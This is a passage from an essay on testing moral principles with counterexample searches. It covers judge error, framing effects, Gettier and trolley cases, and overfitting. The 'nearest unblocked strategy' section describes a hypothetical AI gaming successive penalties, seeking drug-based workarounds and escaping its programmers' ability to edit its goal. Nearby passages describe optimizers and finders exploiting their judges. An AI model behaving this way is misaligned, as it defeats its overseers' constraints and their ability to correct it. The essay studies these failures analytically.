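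The researchers compared verdicts based on the rules with human labels for which instructions to a robot were undesirable. They averaged the results from two conditions, an ordinary one and one in which the prompt told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good. For 32 rules that a model had written, agreement rose from 68.7% to 80.6% after five rounds of amendment. For Asimov's Three Laws, it fell from 75.1% to 67.7% after ten rounds, and most of the drop came with the first amendment.

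The surgery case is a sensible objection to the First Law, so a finder can evidently produce relevant cases about rules of conduct. But no separate judge checks the finder's cases before they are used to amend the rules, so a mistaken case can change a rule as easily as a sound one. The results do not show how many cases were mistaken. They also depend on the quality of the amendments, and much of the benchmark concerns everyday safety, such as wet floors and kitchen knives, where people's moral views seldom conflict.

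*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence about ethical argument more generally. It contains 951 critiques of positions in ethics, decision theory, politics and other fields, and people with relevant expertise rated each one. Models wrote 478 of the critiques, and these were disproportionately weak. The comparison is not entirely fair to the models, because the researchers deliberately added machine-written critiques on which their best model judges disagreed. Still, the ratings suggest that models can produce plausible objections much more easily than good ones.

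### Why a search finds fewer counterexamples as it goes on

The yield of a search is the share of proposed cases that the judge accepts. A falling yield, as in the Counterexample Game, can mean that the definition has improved or that the finder has become worse at finding counterexamples. Suppose that one possible case in 1,000 breaks a definition, and that such cases are 400 times more frequent among the finder's proposals, giving a yield of 40%. The yield drops to 20% if repairs halve the number of breaks, or if the definition stays the same and the finder makes such cases only 200 times more frequent.

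A finder might get worse during a chain because a 95-word definition has more clauses to keep track of than an 11-word one, which makes it easier to propose a case that some clause already handles. The finder may also have used up the objections familiar from its training data.

A third possibility is that the definition has become harder to refute. The search tends to find the obvious counterexamples first, and the remaining ones may be cases on which competent people disagree. In one round about games, a model described children's make-believe with no fixed rules. Opus accepted it as a game that the definition wrongly left out, while four of the five humans said it was not a game. If many of the remaining cases are like this, the yield will be low even for an excellent finder, and it will depend on the judge. The concepts did differ in difficulty. Opus accepted 55% of its own counterexamples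 to definitions of a neighbor but only 12% of those to definitions of a mistake, and the differences were fairly consistent across chains.

Better definitions probably explain part of the early fall in yield in the mixed chains, when rated accuracy was still rising. They explain the later fall less well, because the yield kept dropping after accuracy levelled off. This inference is only as reliable as Opus's accuracy ratings, and it does not show whether the yield fell because the finder was weaker or because the target was harder.

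With some extra work, a tester could find out whether the finder has stopped producing counterexamples because the principle has improved or because the finder has run out of new kinds of cases. Checking every version of the principle against the same fixed set of cases, with verdicts that people have already agreed on, would show whether the principle was improving. Running a different finder on the final version would show whether the first had missed counterexamples. The tester could also plant a flaw. Suppose that after 50 rounds the consent principle has a dozen extra clauses, one of which excludes deceit. The tester removes that clause and runs the finder again. If the finder doesn't produce a case involving a deceived patient or volunteer, its recent lack of success is no reason to think that the principle has improved.

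## Judging whether a case is a real counterexample

The invented search program reported the case of the indebted diver because the judge rated the salvage firm's act 8 out of 10 for wrongness. The rating may be that high because the firm behaved very badly or because the judge overreacted to the story, and the program gets the same score either way.

A finder rewarded for convincing the judge will learn to produce cases the judge misjudges if these are easier to find than real counterexamples. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, since J(x) is a proxy for M(x). The language models that Williams and Carroll trained on user feedback learned to identify the users who were easiest to manipulate. A finder trained on verdicts could similarly learn which topics and wordings most easily get a judge to say "wrong".

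### How many accepted cases are real

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of real counterexamples and 5% of other cases, and a finder sends her 1,000 cases.

| Real counterexamples among the 1,000 | Real cases accepted | Other cases accepted | Share of accepted cases that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (one in ten) | 90 | 45 | 67% |
| 10 (one in a hundred) | 9 | 49.5 | 15% |

The judge is equally good in both rows, but in the second she has more chances to be wrong about a permissible act and fewer real counterexamples to catch. Repairing a principle tends to move a search from the first row towards the second, so counterexamples found late deserve more suspicion than early ones. The judge would accept about 5% of cases even if no real counterexamples were left, so a long search that keeps producing a few accepted cases does not show that the principle still fails.

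The 5% can also change. If the finder learns to present permissible acts so that the judge wrongly accepts 20% of them, the share of accepted cases that are real counterexamples drops from 67% to 33% in the first row and from 15% to 4% in the second. Judges differ in leniency, as Opus and the human raters did in the Counterexample Game.

A similar problem affects ratings of severity, meaning the wrongness of the act the principle permits. Suppose a case's perceived severity is its true severity T plus the judge's error N, where T and N are independent and both normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. When the perceived severity is s, the expected true severity is s/2, because T and N contribute equally to the variation in the ratings.

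The largest of 1,000 draws from a normal distribution is on average about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean. Perceived severity has a standard deviation of √2, so the case with the highest perceived severity out of 1,000 has an average rating of about 4.58, of which only 2.29 is true severity. The worst case among the 1,000 has an average true severity of 3.24, so the finder will often rank a less severe case first.

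Averaging the ratings of four judges with independent errors cuts the error variance to a quarter, so 80% of the top case's apparent severity is real. Averaging doesn't help if all four judges overreact to the same word.

### How much order and wording change people's verdicts

Nobody can measure a judge's error rate directly, because that would require knowing M(x), but psychologists can measure inconsistency. If a judge calls an act wrong under one description and permissible under a morally equivalent one, at least one verdict is mistaken.

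Much of the evidence comes from trolley problems, in which someone can save five people from a runaway trolley by doing something that kills one. In Switch, he diverts the trolley onto a side track, where it kills one person. In Push, he shoves a man into its path. Philosophers often defend judging the two cases differently with the doctrine of double effect, according to which killing someone as a means of saving others is worse than killing someone as a side effect of saving them.

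Some philosophers have responded to experiments on laypeople by claiming that training has improved their own intuitions. This reply is called the expertise defense and is discussed in Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*. Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, tested it by giving professional philosophers and two comparison groups the same pairs of cases in different orders. The order changed the verdicts of all three groups by similar amounts. It also affected which principles the philosophers endorsed afterwards. The doctrine of double effect was accepted by 62% of those who saw the side-effect cases first and 46% of those who saw them second.

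Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the effect in a second experiment, reported in *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all of them PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Everyone rated Switch and either Push or Drop on a scale from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad). In Drop, the agent pulls a lever to drop the victim through a trapdoor.

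Switch got an average rating of 3.2 (slightly good) when it came first and 4.2 (slightly bad) when it came second, a difference of 0.62 standard deviations. Push's average rating changed much less, from 5.5 when it came first to 5.2 when it came second.

In a disaster scenario, the participants also chose between saving a fixed number of people for certain and taking a gamble with the same expected result. Among the philosophers, 79% preferred the gamble when the options were worded in terms of deaths, and 32% did when they were worded in terms of lives saved. The figures for the other participants were 83% and 43%.

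Half of the participants had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were told to think about other ways of describing the case. They took nearly twice as long or more, but order and wording affected their answers just as much. Philosophers who claimed expertise on these problems or said they already had stable opinions were no less affected, although these groups were so small that the study could have missed a modest benefit. The effect of order on philosophers' endorsement of the doctrine did not reappear, so the evidence that order changes verdicts on cases is stronger than the evidence that it changes people's principles.

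*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) provides the most comprehensive estimate of the effect of wording, combining 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. Describing the same options by their good or bad outcomes shifted judgments by 0.50 standard deviations when different people saw the two descriptions. Correcting for journals' tendency to publish larger effects reduced the estimate to 0.22. About 85% of the results came from a single puzzle about a disease outbreak or variants of it, so the average is less informative about other kinds of case.

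The order of cases probably affects judgments more in a counterexample search than in ordinary life. According to *Order effects in moral judgment* (2012), order shifts judgments only of normally acceptable acts, and only when they come immediately after a case that people find unacceptable, though the small change in Push suggests that this pattern has exceptions. A judge working through a finder's reports sees one apparently wrong act after another, so a permissible act in the middle of the batch may look worse.

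### Whether most verdicts would stay the same

Walter Sinnott-Armstrong argues from such findings that moral intuitions are unreliable and that nobody is justified in relying on them without independent support. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, replies that this follows only if order or wording is likely enough to determine the verdict. She estimates this likelihood from the difference between groups.

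In one of Demaree-Cotton's examples, a man lies to a woman about a fault in the car he is selling her, and the two are either strangers or friends. Of the people who read the strangers version first, 88% judged the lie to a friend worse, compared with 66% of those who read the friends version first. Demaree-Cotton infers a 22% chance that order determined any given person's answer. Across the significant effects she reviews, about 80% of judgments on average would have stayed the same. She is inclined to think this is good enough to give moral judgments initial justification, which further evidence could overturn.

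McDonald and colleagues reject the inference from groups to individuals. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, similarly argue that experiments in which each person sees only one version cannot show how many people would change their minds. In the car example, changes in opposite directions may partly cancel out. If 34% of people would change one way and 12% the other, the group totals would still be 88% and 66%. The share who would change their answer could therefore be anywhere from 22% to 46%, and finding out requires asking the same people about both versions.

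If a fifth of people change their verdict between two descriptions of the same case, the average error rate is at least 10%, because each of them is wrong under one of the descriptions. The rate could be higher, since the 80% who give the same verdict may be wrong both times.

Demaree-Cotton asks whether ordinary moral beliefs are justified, and an error rate of 10% may be tolerable there. It is much worse in a search that collects the judge's errors. If one submitted case in a hundred were a real counterexample, and the judge in the earlier example wrongly accepted 10% of the others instead of 5%, only 8% of the accepted cases would be real. Andow adds in *Reliable but not home free?* that framing can change the strength of an intuition without changing the verdict, which matters for any search that ranks cases by rated severity.

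### Judges who face persuasion or distraction

A finder that can argue for its cases might try to persuade the people judging them, which nobody did in the experiments on order and wording. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how far AI systems can move people's opinions when told to. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader, and then rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, who had researched the issues and could win cash prizes.

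The AI systems shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Of the participants who had opposed their assigned proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI system, compared with 24–34% across the groups of human persuaders.

Conversations with more factual claims tended to be more persuasive, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. Participants were poor at noticing when their partner had made things up. When the researchers limited the AI system to human speed and message length, it did no better than debaters who had extra coaching. But those debaters moved opinions by almost 10 points compared with a neutral conversation, so a word limit would reduce a finder's influence without removing it.

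Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI systems' persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The experiments concerned policy opinions and, in one study, donations to charity. A judge may be harder to persuade about whether a described act is wrong, especially if she expects the finder to argue for a particular answer.

Automated searches often use a language model as the judge, and models have their own weaknesses. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) collected 60 short texts and pictures that were pleasant, neutral or unpleasant, such as a description of a picnic or a foul smell. They placed this irrelevant material before moral questions and tested four families of models.

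The largest effect appeared when models chose what to do themselves. In clear-cut situations, unpleasant texts made Llama 3.2, a small model from Meta, over 30 percentage points less likely to choose the action that followed a moral rule. Neutral texts also made this choice less likely, and the difference between unpleasant and neutral texts was much smaller than 30 points. When models judged other people's actions, which is closer to a judge's work, unpleasant texts raised Qwen3-4B's rate of answering "It's wrong" by more than 20 points. GPT-4.1 showed no significant change on these questions.

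Three of the four models tested were small and none is recent, so the size of these shifts is a poor guide to how a current frontier model would behave. The attempts to prevent the shifts are still informative. Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context didn't consistently help and made some models worse. Letting a model reason before it answered reduced the shifts but didn't eliminate them.

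### Whether strong reactions to vivid cases count as evidence

Philosophers disagree about how much of this should worry someone testing a principle. Debunkers hold that vivid cases trigger reactions that do not track right and wrong. A good example is Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second experiment, in which many people apparently reacted to a feature that they did not think mattered. In both Push and Drop, the agent kills one person as a means of saving five, and the main difference is whether he uses his hands or a lever. People rated Push at 5.3 and Drop at 4.5. Yet when the experimenters asked about the general principle, only 10–16% of philosophers, and about as few of the others, said that harming someone in a personal, face-to-face way was worse, and more of them said it was better.

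Defenders of intuition reply that stable, reflective verdicts are still evidence. Demaree-Cotton notes that in several studies, order did not affect whether people would permit pushing a man off a footbridge. Outside ethics, wording has less influence on strongly held attitudes, and experimenters tend to choose dilemmas on which opinion is weak or divided. She thinks rewording is unlikely to change the judgment that it is wrong to torture a child. The Experimental Philosophy Blog suggests that some framing effects reveal a conflict between stable intuitions. Someone may firmly believe that a reckless agent who causes no harm deserves little blame, that another who acts identically but causes harm deserves a lot, and that luck should make no difference to blame. One of these beliefs must be false, but asking the person again will not show which.

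The disagreement is easier to assess using odds. The judge in the first example calls 90% of wrong acts wrong and 5% of permissible acts wrong, so she is 18 times as likely to call an act wrong when it is wrong as when it is permissible. If one submitted case in ten is real, the odds that a case is real are 1 to 9 before she calls the act wrong and 18 to 9, or 2 to 1, afterward. If a vivid description leads her to call 45% of permissible acts wrong, the ratio falls from 18 to 2. The odds after her verdict are then only 2 to 9, an 18% chance that the case is real.

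To dismiss a verdict altogether, a debunker would have to show that the ratio is close to 1 for that sort of case, and the experiments on order and wording do not show this. Defenders can cite evidence that people's verdicts are stable on familiar cases, but this does not establish that the ratio stays high for cases that a finder has selected because they provoke a strong reaction. Stable verdicts can also be wrong if everyone shares the same error. If Hare is right about the effects of a good upbringing, people will condemn his sheriff under every wording, whether or not the sheriff acted wrongly.

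The case of the deceived volunteers is a strong counterexample on either view. Few people change their verdict when the case is told differently, and judges can explain what is wrong with the researcher's act without appealing to a feeling. The diver's case is weaker because the judge's rating rose as the program added details to the story.

### Checks on the diver's case

The tester can begin by limiting what the finder controls. The finder submits the facts of the diver's case in a fixed format, without any argument, and someone else rewrites them in neutral language. The finder should be a different system from the judge, since two copies of one model are likely to share mistakes. It should also never receive the final judge's verdicts, or it could start optimizing for those as well.

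Fresh judges then assess the case without knowing the principle, the first judge's rating or that anybody has proposed the case as a counterexample. The tester mixes it with plainly permissible ordinary cases, which also shows how often these judges condemn permissible acts. Suppose that one case in a hundred is a real counterexample and the tester keeps only cases that both the first judge and a second one accept. If the second judge is as accurate as the first and her errors are independent, the share of accepted cases that are real rises from 15% to 77%. If she repeats half of the first judge's false acceptances, it rises only to 25%. Either way, she rejects a tenth of the real counterexamples that the first judge accepted.

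A minimal pair, two versions of a case that differ in one feature, can show whether it matters that the firm made the loan. In the second version, the diver owes the same amount to a bank that has no connection with the firm. If judges rate the firm's act 8 in both versions, they are not reacting to its plan to trap him.

The result may depend on how the tester presents the pair. In *Moral preference reversals*, Landy and colleagues report six studies in which comparisons between acts changed with the method of asking. When people rated the acts separately, they judged directly killing one person to save many worse than indirectly killing one to save a few. When they saw the two acts together, they judged the indirect killing worse. The tester should therefore show the two versions of the diver's case separately to some judges and together to others, and treat a disagreement between the two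 groups as a reason for doubt.

Next, the tester varies details that should make no difference, such as the diver's name, the weather and the smell of the boat. Deciding which details are irrelevant can itself require moral judgment. In a study that Demaree-Cotton reviews, 53% of non-philosophers thought that a man named Jim was morally obliged to shoot one person to save others, but only 19% thought so when the story said "you" instead of "Jim". Sinnott-Armstrong treats the change as irrelevant. Demaree-Cotton doubts this, because readers know much more about their own motives and abilities than about Jim's.

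Finally, the tester asks the judge which feature makes the firm's act wrong. The answer needs testing too, because people can misidentify what they're reacting to. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's second experiment, 60% of the non-philosophers who saw Push endorsed the doctrine of double effect, compared with 50% of those who saw Drop. The doctrine does not distinguish Push from Drop, so some people seem to have used it to explain a reaction to the physical contact.

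If the judge says that the firm wronged the diver by creating the debt that left him unable to refuse, the tester can put the same feature into a different story. For example, a clinic lends a patient money so that she cannot refuse to join its drug trial. If fresh judges condemn the clinic too, but not when the debt is unrelated to the trial, there is good reason to think the feature matters. If the tester finds no such feature, the judge may still be right about the diver. But a clause added to the consent principle because of the diver's case would then exclude little more than that case, and if the verdict was mistaken, the clause would make the principle mistaken too.

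## Repairing a principle after a counterexample

Adding a clause to exclude one bad case can let in another or exclude a good one. The best-documented repairs of this kind are to the definition of knowledge, which philosophers have been revising since Edmund Gettier published two counterexamples in 1963.

### Defining knowledge

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* gives the traditional definition of knowledge, on which a person knows something if and only if it is true, the person believes it, and the belief is justified. True belief alone isn't enough. For example, if a lawyer tricks a jury into a belief that happens to be true, the jurors don't know it.

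Zagzebski (1994) retells one of Gettier's cases in *The Inescapability of Gettier Problems*. Smith shows you a new Ford he says is his, along with the bill of sale, so you believe that he owns a Ford. You infer that either Smith owns a Ford or Brown is in Barcelona, although you don't know where Brown is. Smith is lying and owns no Ford, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Your belief is justified and true, but it hardly counts as knowledge. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gettier Problems*, almost all epistemologists agreed that Gettier had refuted the definition of knowledge as justified true belief.

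An obvious repair was to add that the belief must not rest on a false premise. Your belief rested on "Smith owns a Ford", so it no longer counted as knowledge. In 1974 Richard Feldman described someone who reaches the same belief without the false premise. You notice that a person in your office has told you he owns a Ford and shown you the papers. It is true that he did both, and you infer directly from this that somebody in the office owns a Ford. Smith doesn't own one, but a colleague you have never thought about does.

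Alvin Goldman had already proposed in 1967 that the fact must help to cause the belief. This excludes Feldman's case, because the colleague's car did not help to cause your belief. Goldman published the best-known case against his own proposal in 1976. In Zagzebski's version, you are driving through a district where the inhabitants have put up three fake barn fronts for every real barn. You look at a real one and think, "That's a fine barn." The barn causes your belief in the normal way, but you would have thought the same about a fake.

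Another repair, called a defeasibility condition, requires that no further truth would have undermined the belief if the person had learned it. Learning about the fake barns would undermine your belief, so the condition rules it out as knowledge. But in 1969 Keith Lehrer and Thomas Paxson showed that such a condition can exclude too much. Suppose you see Tom Grabit steal a library book. Unknown to you, his mother has said that Tom was far away and that his identical twin was in the library. Learning that she said this would undermine your belief. But she is a compulsive liar and there is no twin, so you surely did know that Tom took the book.

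A weaker condition allows other counterexamples. Zagzebski imagines a doctor, Dr Jones, who has excellent evidence that her patient has virus X. His symptoms fit no other known virus and his antibody levels are very high. In fact an unknown virus is causing the symptoms, and the antibodies remain from an old infection. He has also just caught virus X, but too recently for it to have affected his symptoms or antibody levels. Dr Jones's belief is true and justified, no false belief supports it, and no evidence available to her counts significantly against it. She still doesn't know that he has virus X.

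### Zagzebski's recipe

The case of Dr Jones comes from a recipe that Zagzebski uses against any analysis of knowledge as true belief plus something else:

1. Start with a belief that is justified well enough for knowledge but is false because of bad luck.
2. Leave the justification as it is and add some unrelated good luck that makes the belief true.

The result is a justified true belief that isn't knowledge, because the person could just as easily have been wrong. In Gettier's own narrower pattern, as the philosopher John Turri describes it, the person deduces a true conclusion from a justified false belief. Zagzebski's recipe needs no deduction, so forbidding false premises doesn't block it. Adding conditions to justification doesn't block it either, as long as a false belief can meet them all.

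Zagzebski considers three responses to Gettier cases. The first is to define justification so that no false belief is ever justified, but this makes the separate requirement of truth redundant, and few philosophers have accepted such a definition. A strong defeasibility condition also makes that requirement redundant, because there is always some truth that would expose a false belief. The second is to make justification nearly independent of truth, but knowledge would then involve so much luck that Gettier cases could count as knowledge. The third is to add a condition to the analysis that explicitly mentions luck.

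Someone searching for counterexamples to the consent principle can use a simpler method: describe a case in which a person signs without the understanding or willingness that usually goes with a signature.

### From double effect to the trolley

Moral philosophers have a similar series about when someone may kill one person to save several. Philippa Foot began it in 1967 by comparing the driver of a runaway tram, who can steer away from five people towards one, with a judge who can prevent a deadly riot by framing an innocent man. The driver may steer towards the one, but the judge may not frame the man. The doctrine of double effect explains the difference, since the judge would use a death as a means and the driver would only foresee one.

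Foot then gave a counterexample to the doctrine. A hospital can save five patients by making a gas, but this will release lethal fumes into the room of another patient, who cannot be moved. His death would be only a side effect, yet making the gas seems wrong. Foot suggested instead that the duty not to harm people is stronger than the duty to help them. The hospital would harm one patient in order to help five, whereas the driver will kill somebody whatever he does and should therefore kill as few as possible.

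Judith Jarvis Thomson's 1985 version, restated in Powers's *Moral Overfitting*, replaces the driver with a bystander who can throw a switch to divert the trolley from five people to one. Throwing the switch would kill one person, while doing nothing would only fail to help five, so Foot's principle forbids him to throw it. Most people think he may. Thomson proposed that someone may turn an existing threat from more people onto fewer if the means used do not themselves violate anyone's rights. This allows the bystander to throw the switch but not to push a man in front of the trolley.

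Frances Kamm found a case that this proposal does not cover. Five people are sitting on a large turntable in the trolley's path. Nobody can divert the trolley, but someone can rotate the turntable to move the five out of the way. Doing so will kill a bystander who was in no danger. Kamm thinks rotating it is permissible, even though this creates a new threat instead of redirecting the existing one. Her principle, roughly, allows harm that results from the greater good itself but forbids harm that is needed to produce that good. In this case, the greater good is the five moving to safety, and that movement causes the bystander's death.

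Thomson also considered a case in which the side track loops back towards the five, so that the trolley misses them only because it hits the one. She thought that an extra piece of track could make no moral difference. If she was right, someone may turn the trolley even when hitting the one is what saves the five. In reply, Kamm distinguished acting in order to hit him from acting because he will be hit. On her account, the agent relies on the collision without intending it.

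In 2008 Thomson changed her mind and argued that the original bystander is not permitted to turn the trolley. If her later view is right, Foot's principle had given the correct answer about him, and the repairs made to accommodate his case were unnecessary.

### Lakatos on refuted conjectures

In *Proofs and Refutations*, first published as articles in 1963–64, Imre Lakatos distinguished several ways of responding to a counterexample. His main example is Euler's formula for polyhedra, in which the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces equals 2. For a cube, this is 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. A cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has twice as many of each, so the result is 4.

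A defender of the formula can redefine "polyhedron" so that the hollow cube doesn't count as one. He can restrict the formula to convex polyhedra, which have no holes or dents. Or he can find the step in the proof that fails. A standard proof removes one face and stretches the remaining surface flat, which is impossible for the hollow cube because it has two separate surfaces. The defender can then state the formula for every polyhedron that can be flattened in this way. This version covers many dented shapes that the convex version excludes, and it explains why the hollow cube is an exception.

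The same options are available for the case of the deceived volunteers. Saying that they "did not really consent" redefines consent. Adding "except in medical research" restricts the principle, but the same problem arises when a landlord deceives a tenant. The third option is to ask why consent should make an act permissible. A plausible answer is that people are entitled to decide what happens to them, which assumes that they know what they are deciding about. The principle should therefore require that people understand the act they consent to.

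This repair also covers the tenant and a patient who signs a form in a language she cannot read. In practice, though, a machine can check a signature much more easily than it can check whether somebody understood the form.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Engineers who forbid one bad behavior at a time face a further problem. Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an article on a website where Yudkowsky explained problems in AI alignment, describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it organizes files, tells jokes and helps landladies take out the garbage. After its programmers make it more capable, it starts planning to give people heroin. They notice in time and subtract 100 points from the score of any outcome in which it gives people heroin. They add more patches as the AI becomes more capable.

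| What the programmers penalize | What the AI plans next |
|---|---|
| The AI giving people heroin | Give them cocaine |
| The AI giving people any prohibited drug | Invent a drug that is not on the list |
| The AI forcing any psychoactive drug on people | Build a separate machine to give them heroin |
| Any machine forcing heroin on people | Pay humans to do it |
| Anyone giving people such drugs against their will | Run advertisements persuading people to take heroin voluntarily |
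| AIs persuading people to use drugs | Go back to helping landladies |

The programmers add a penalty for giving people drugs against their will, but this patch relies on consent, so the AI plans to obtain consent by advertising. Later the programmers seem to have succeeded, but the AI keeps improving until they can no longer edit its goal. It then discovers that it could alter people's brains to produce extreme levels of natural opiates.

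Arbital lists the conditions under which this pattern is likely. The system must be searching for ways to achieve its goal, so that whatever made the forbidden option attractive also makes similar options attractive. There must be too many similar options for anyone to list. In tic-tac-toe, by contrast, a programmer can forbid the center square and check that no other square serves the same purpose. The programmers must also be unable to specify exactly what they value, as they can in chess, where the rules define a win. Human behavior provides some support, since people often respond to a new law against a profitable practice by adopting one that barely complies.

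A commenter on the article doubts that anyone will build a system to maximize a goal while avoiding a list of bad methods, because that approach looks hopeless from the start. The reply is that other designs may also turn out to search for a maximum once someone works out their details, so the problem could reappear even if nobody chose that approach.

### Patching the consent principle twice

The same thing happens with the consent principle. Suppose a program recruits people for a dangerous drug trial and scores each recruitment method by the share of people who sign.

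| Recruitment method | Share who sign |
|---|---|
| Tell people the trial is safe | 90% |
| Put the risks on page 38 of the form | 87% |
| Lend people money they cannot repay, then offer the trial as a way to clear the debt | 82% |
| Explain the risks plainly and pay fairly | 35% |

Under the original principle, the program gets consent by telling people something false about the act. The designer adds a clause saying that consent does not count if anyone has done this. The program then states the risks truthfully, but on page 38 of a document, where few people read them. The designer adds that someone must also have told each person every serious risk in plain words. The program then lends people money and explains the risks honestly to borrowers who can't afford to refuse.

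The two patches have reduced the share who sign by only eight points, from 90% to 82%, while honest recruitment would get 35%. If a program's score barely drops after a patch, the program has probably found a close substitute for the forbidden method.

### Where the philosophical precedent fails

The history of philosophy is an imperfect guide to this kind of patching, because a philosopher's repair can be worth making even if it fails. Foot's gas case drew attention to the difference between harming people and failing to help them, and Zagzebski developed her recipe from thirty years of failed definitions. By contrast, subtracting points for heroin doesn't help anyone understand why the plan was bad, and it leaves the AI with the same reason to choose it. Programmers can learn more by asking what their goal left out, as Lakatos' third response would suggest.

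Failed definitions also do little harm. People went on knowing things after 1963 even though philosophers could not define knowledge, so critics can take decades to find the next counterexample. In Arbital's story, each failed patch is harmless only because the programmers discover the AI's next plan before the AI carries it out.

### How many errors a learner has to make

Learning theory, the mathematical study of learning from examples, gives a more hopeful result under generous assumptions. Suppose exactly one of a million candidate principles is correct and the judge never makes a mistake. For each new case, the learner adopts the majority verdict of the remaining candidates. The judge then gives the correct verdict, and the learner discards every candidate that got the case wrong.

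Each time the learner errs, at least half of the remaining candidates were wrong, and it discards them. After k errors, at most 1,000,000/2ᵏ candidates remain. The correct one is always among them, so 2ᵏ cannot exceed 1,000,000. Since 2²⁰ is 1,048,576, the learner errs at most 19 times, however long the search continues.

People usually patch principles differently. They hold one principle until a counterexample refutes it, then adopt another that fits the cases so far. With bad luck, someone doing this could err 999,999 times on the same million candidates. Considering many principles at once is therefore much safer than repeatedly replacing a favorite, provided the correct one is among the candidates.

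The limit of 19 does not apply if the threshold can be any real number. Suppose consent makes a dangerous job permissible only if the risk of death is below some number between 0 and 1. A finder can always propose a risk halfway between the highest one known to be permissible and the lowest one known to be too high. Either verdict is consistent with the earlier cases, so the learner's prediction may be wrong. Each error halves the gap but never closes it, so the errors can continue forever.

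The errors may shrink, though. After 20 of them the gap is narrower than one in a million, and taking a risk that exceeds the threshold by so little may be only trivially wrong. Small errors matter more at other thresholds, such as the dose at which a drug becomes lethal. If the cases came at random instead of from a finder, errors would also become rarer over time.

The result depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If she errs independently in 5% of cases, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 verdicts is false. A single false verdict makes the learner permanently discard the correct principle.

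### When to leave the principle alone

In *Overfitting and Degrees of Freedom*, a draft chapter of his 2024 book *Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy*, Williamson (2023) calls such a method "error-fragile", a term from Joshua Alexander and Jonathan Weinberg. He thinks many philosophers use one, since they treat a theory as refuted as soon as enough people accept a counterexample and have no proper way to discover that the verdict was mistaken.

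Weatherson thinks that intuitions can be wrong, so he judges a theory only partly by how well it fits intuitions about cases, giving more weight to strong ones. He also asks whether the theory is simple, whether its general consequences are acceptable, and whether it picks out something theoretically important. For example, people once wrongly classed whales as fish because whales live in water, which is not the most important thing that fish have in common. Weatherson thinks it possible, though perhaps not likely, that knowledge is justified true belief and that people are wrong about Gettier cases.

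He observes that moral philosophers already reason this way about utilitarianism. Its unwelcome verdicts count against it, but few people think they refute it immediately. A theory still cannot ignore intuition altogether. The theory that a person knows every truth merely by existing is very simple, but it conflicts with nearly everything we think about knowledge.

Williamson's case against patching comes from statistics. A curve with as many adjustable numbers as there are measurements can pass exactly through all of them. If some measurements are wrong, the curve fits the errors too, and it will probably miss the next measurements. Statisticians call this overfitting. A simpler curve misses some points, but it usually predicts new ones better and makes the bad measurements stand out.

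According to Williamson, philosophers overfit when they add an "and" clause to exclude one case and an "or" clause to admit another. The definitions in the Counterexample Game look overfitted too, since they grew much longer without becoming more accurate. Williamson traces many of the bad data to heuristics, quick rules of thumb that people may use without noticing. *Contributions to Symposium on Overfitting and Heuristics in Philosophy* describes one that bears directly on ethics, the habit of adding up reasons as if they were weights on a scale, which gives wrong results when reasons interact.

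Williamson nevertheless rejects Weatherson's suggestion about knowledge. A defender of the old definition would have to identify the heuristic that misleads people about Gettier cases and show independently that they use it. The defender would also have to explain why the word "know" refers to justified true belief if people do not use it that way. Williamson knows of no promising attempt. He adds that animals and young children know things even though it seems out of place to ask whether their beliefs are justified. In his view, the definition was already an awkward combination of unrelated conditions, and Gettier's critics were not defending a correct analysis.

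Some readers think Williamson dismisses too much. One reader, replying to *Williamson “the bullet-biter”* (Leiter 2025), argues that a theory should explain a robust pattern in how people use language, not blame it on a heuristic. This reader is less sure that the point applies to metaphysics, and it is weaker still for ethics if Hare is right about the effects of upbringing. Another reader recommends agnosticism. Someone who finds the simple theory implausible and every alternative defective can decline to accept any of them until a better one appears.

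Greco, in *Biting Bullets*, discusses the objection that complexity may not be the problem Williamson takes it to be, since modern AI models have enormous numbers of adjustable parameters and still predict new data well. Greco reports Williamson's reply that philosophers usually want understanding, which a model with trillions of parameters does not provide. This reply works for someone who wants to know why acts are wrong, but it is less convincing for an engineer who mainly needs correct verdicts on new cases.

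Overfitting is also harder to detect in ethics. A biologist can test a curve on a new plant, but Powers concedes that it is unclear how to check a moral theory's predictions against the moral facts. A tester can set some cases aside while repairing a principle and try the new version on them afterwards, but this measures how well the repaired principle predicts the judge's verdicts, including her mistaken ones.

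Adding complexity is sometimes right. Williamson's example is Saul Kripke's work around 1960 on the logic of possibility and necessity, which added a new element to the existing models and quickly proved useful in linguistics and computer science too. A repair to a moral principle similarly deserves more confidence if it settles cases that played no part in suggesting it. For example, the case of the deceived volunteers suggested requiring people to understand what they consent to, and this requirement also settles the case of the patient who cannot read the form.

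A clause about employers who lend money to divers meets this standard only if it also explains cases such as the clinic that traps its patient with a loan. Until someone tests this, a philosopher can leave the diver as an unexplained exception. An engineer whose optimizer already follows the consent principle is less free to wait, because the optimizer may start making the loans. She can forbid the loans immediately as a stopgap and leave open what, if anything, is wrong with the principle.

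## Hedging a principle so that it tolerates exceptions

Anyone who leaves the diver's case as an unexplained exception has given up the claim that the consent principle always holds. They now hold a hedged version of the principle, and philosophers usually signal the hedge with "other things equal" or the Latin *ceteris paribus*.

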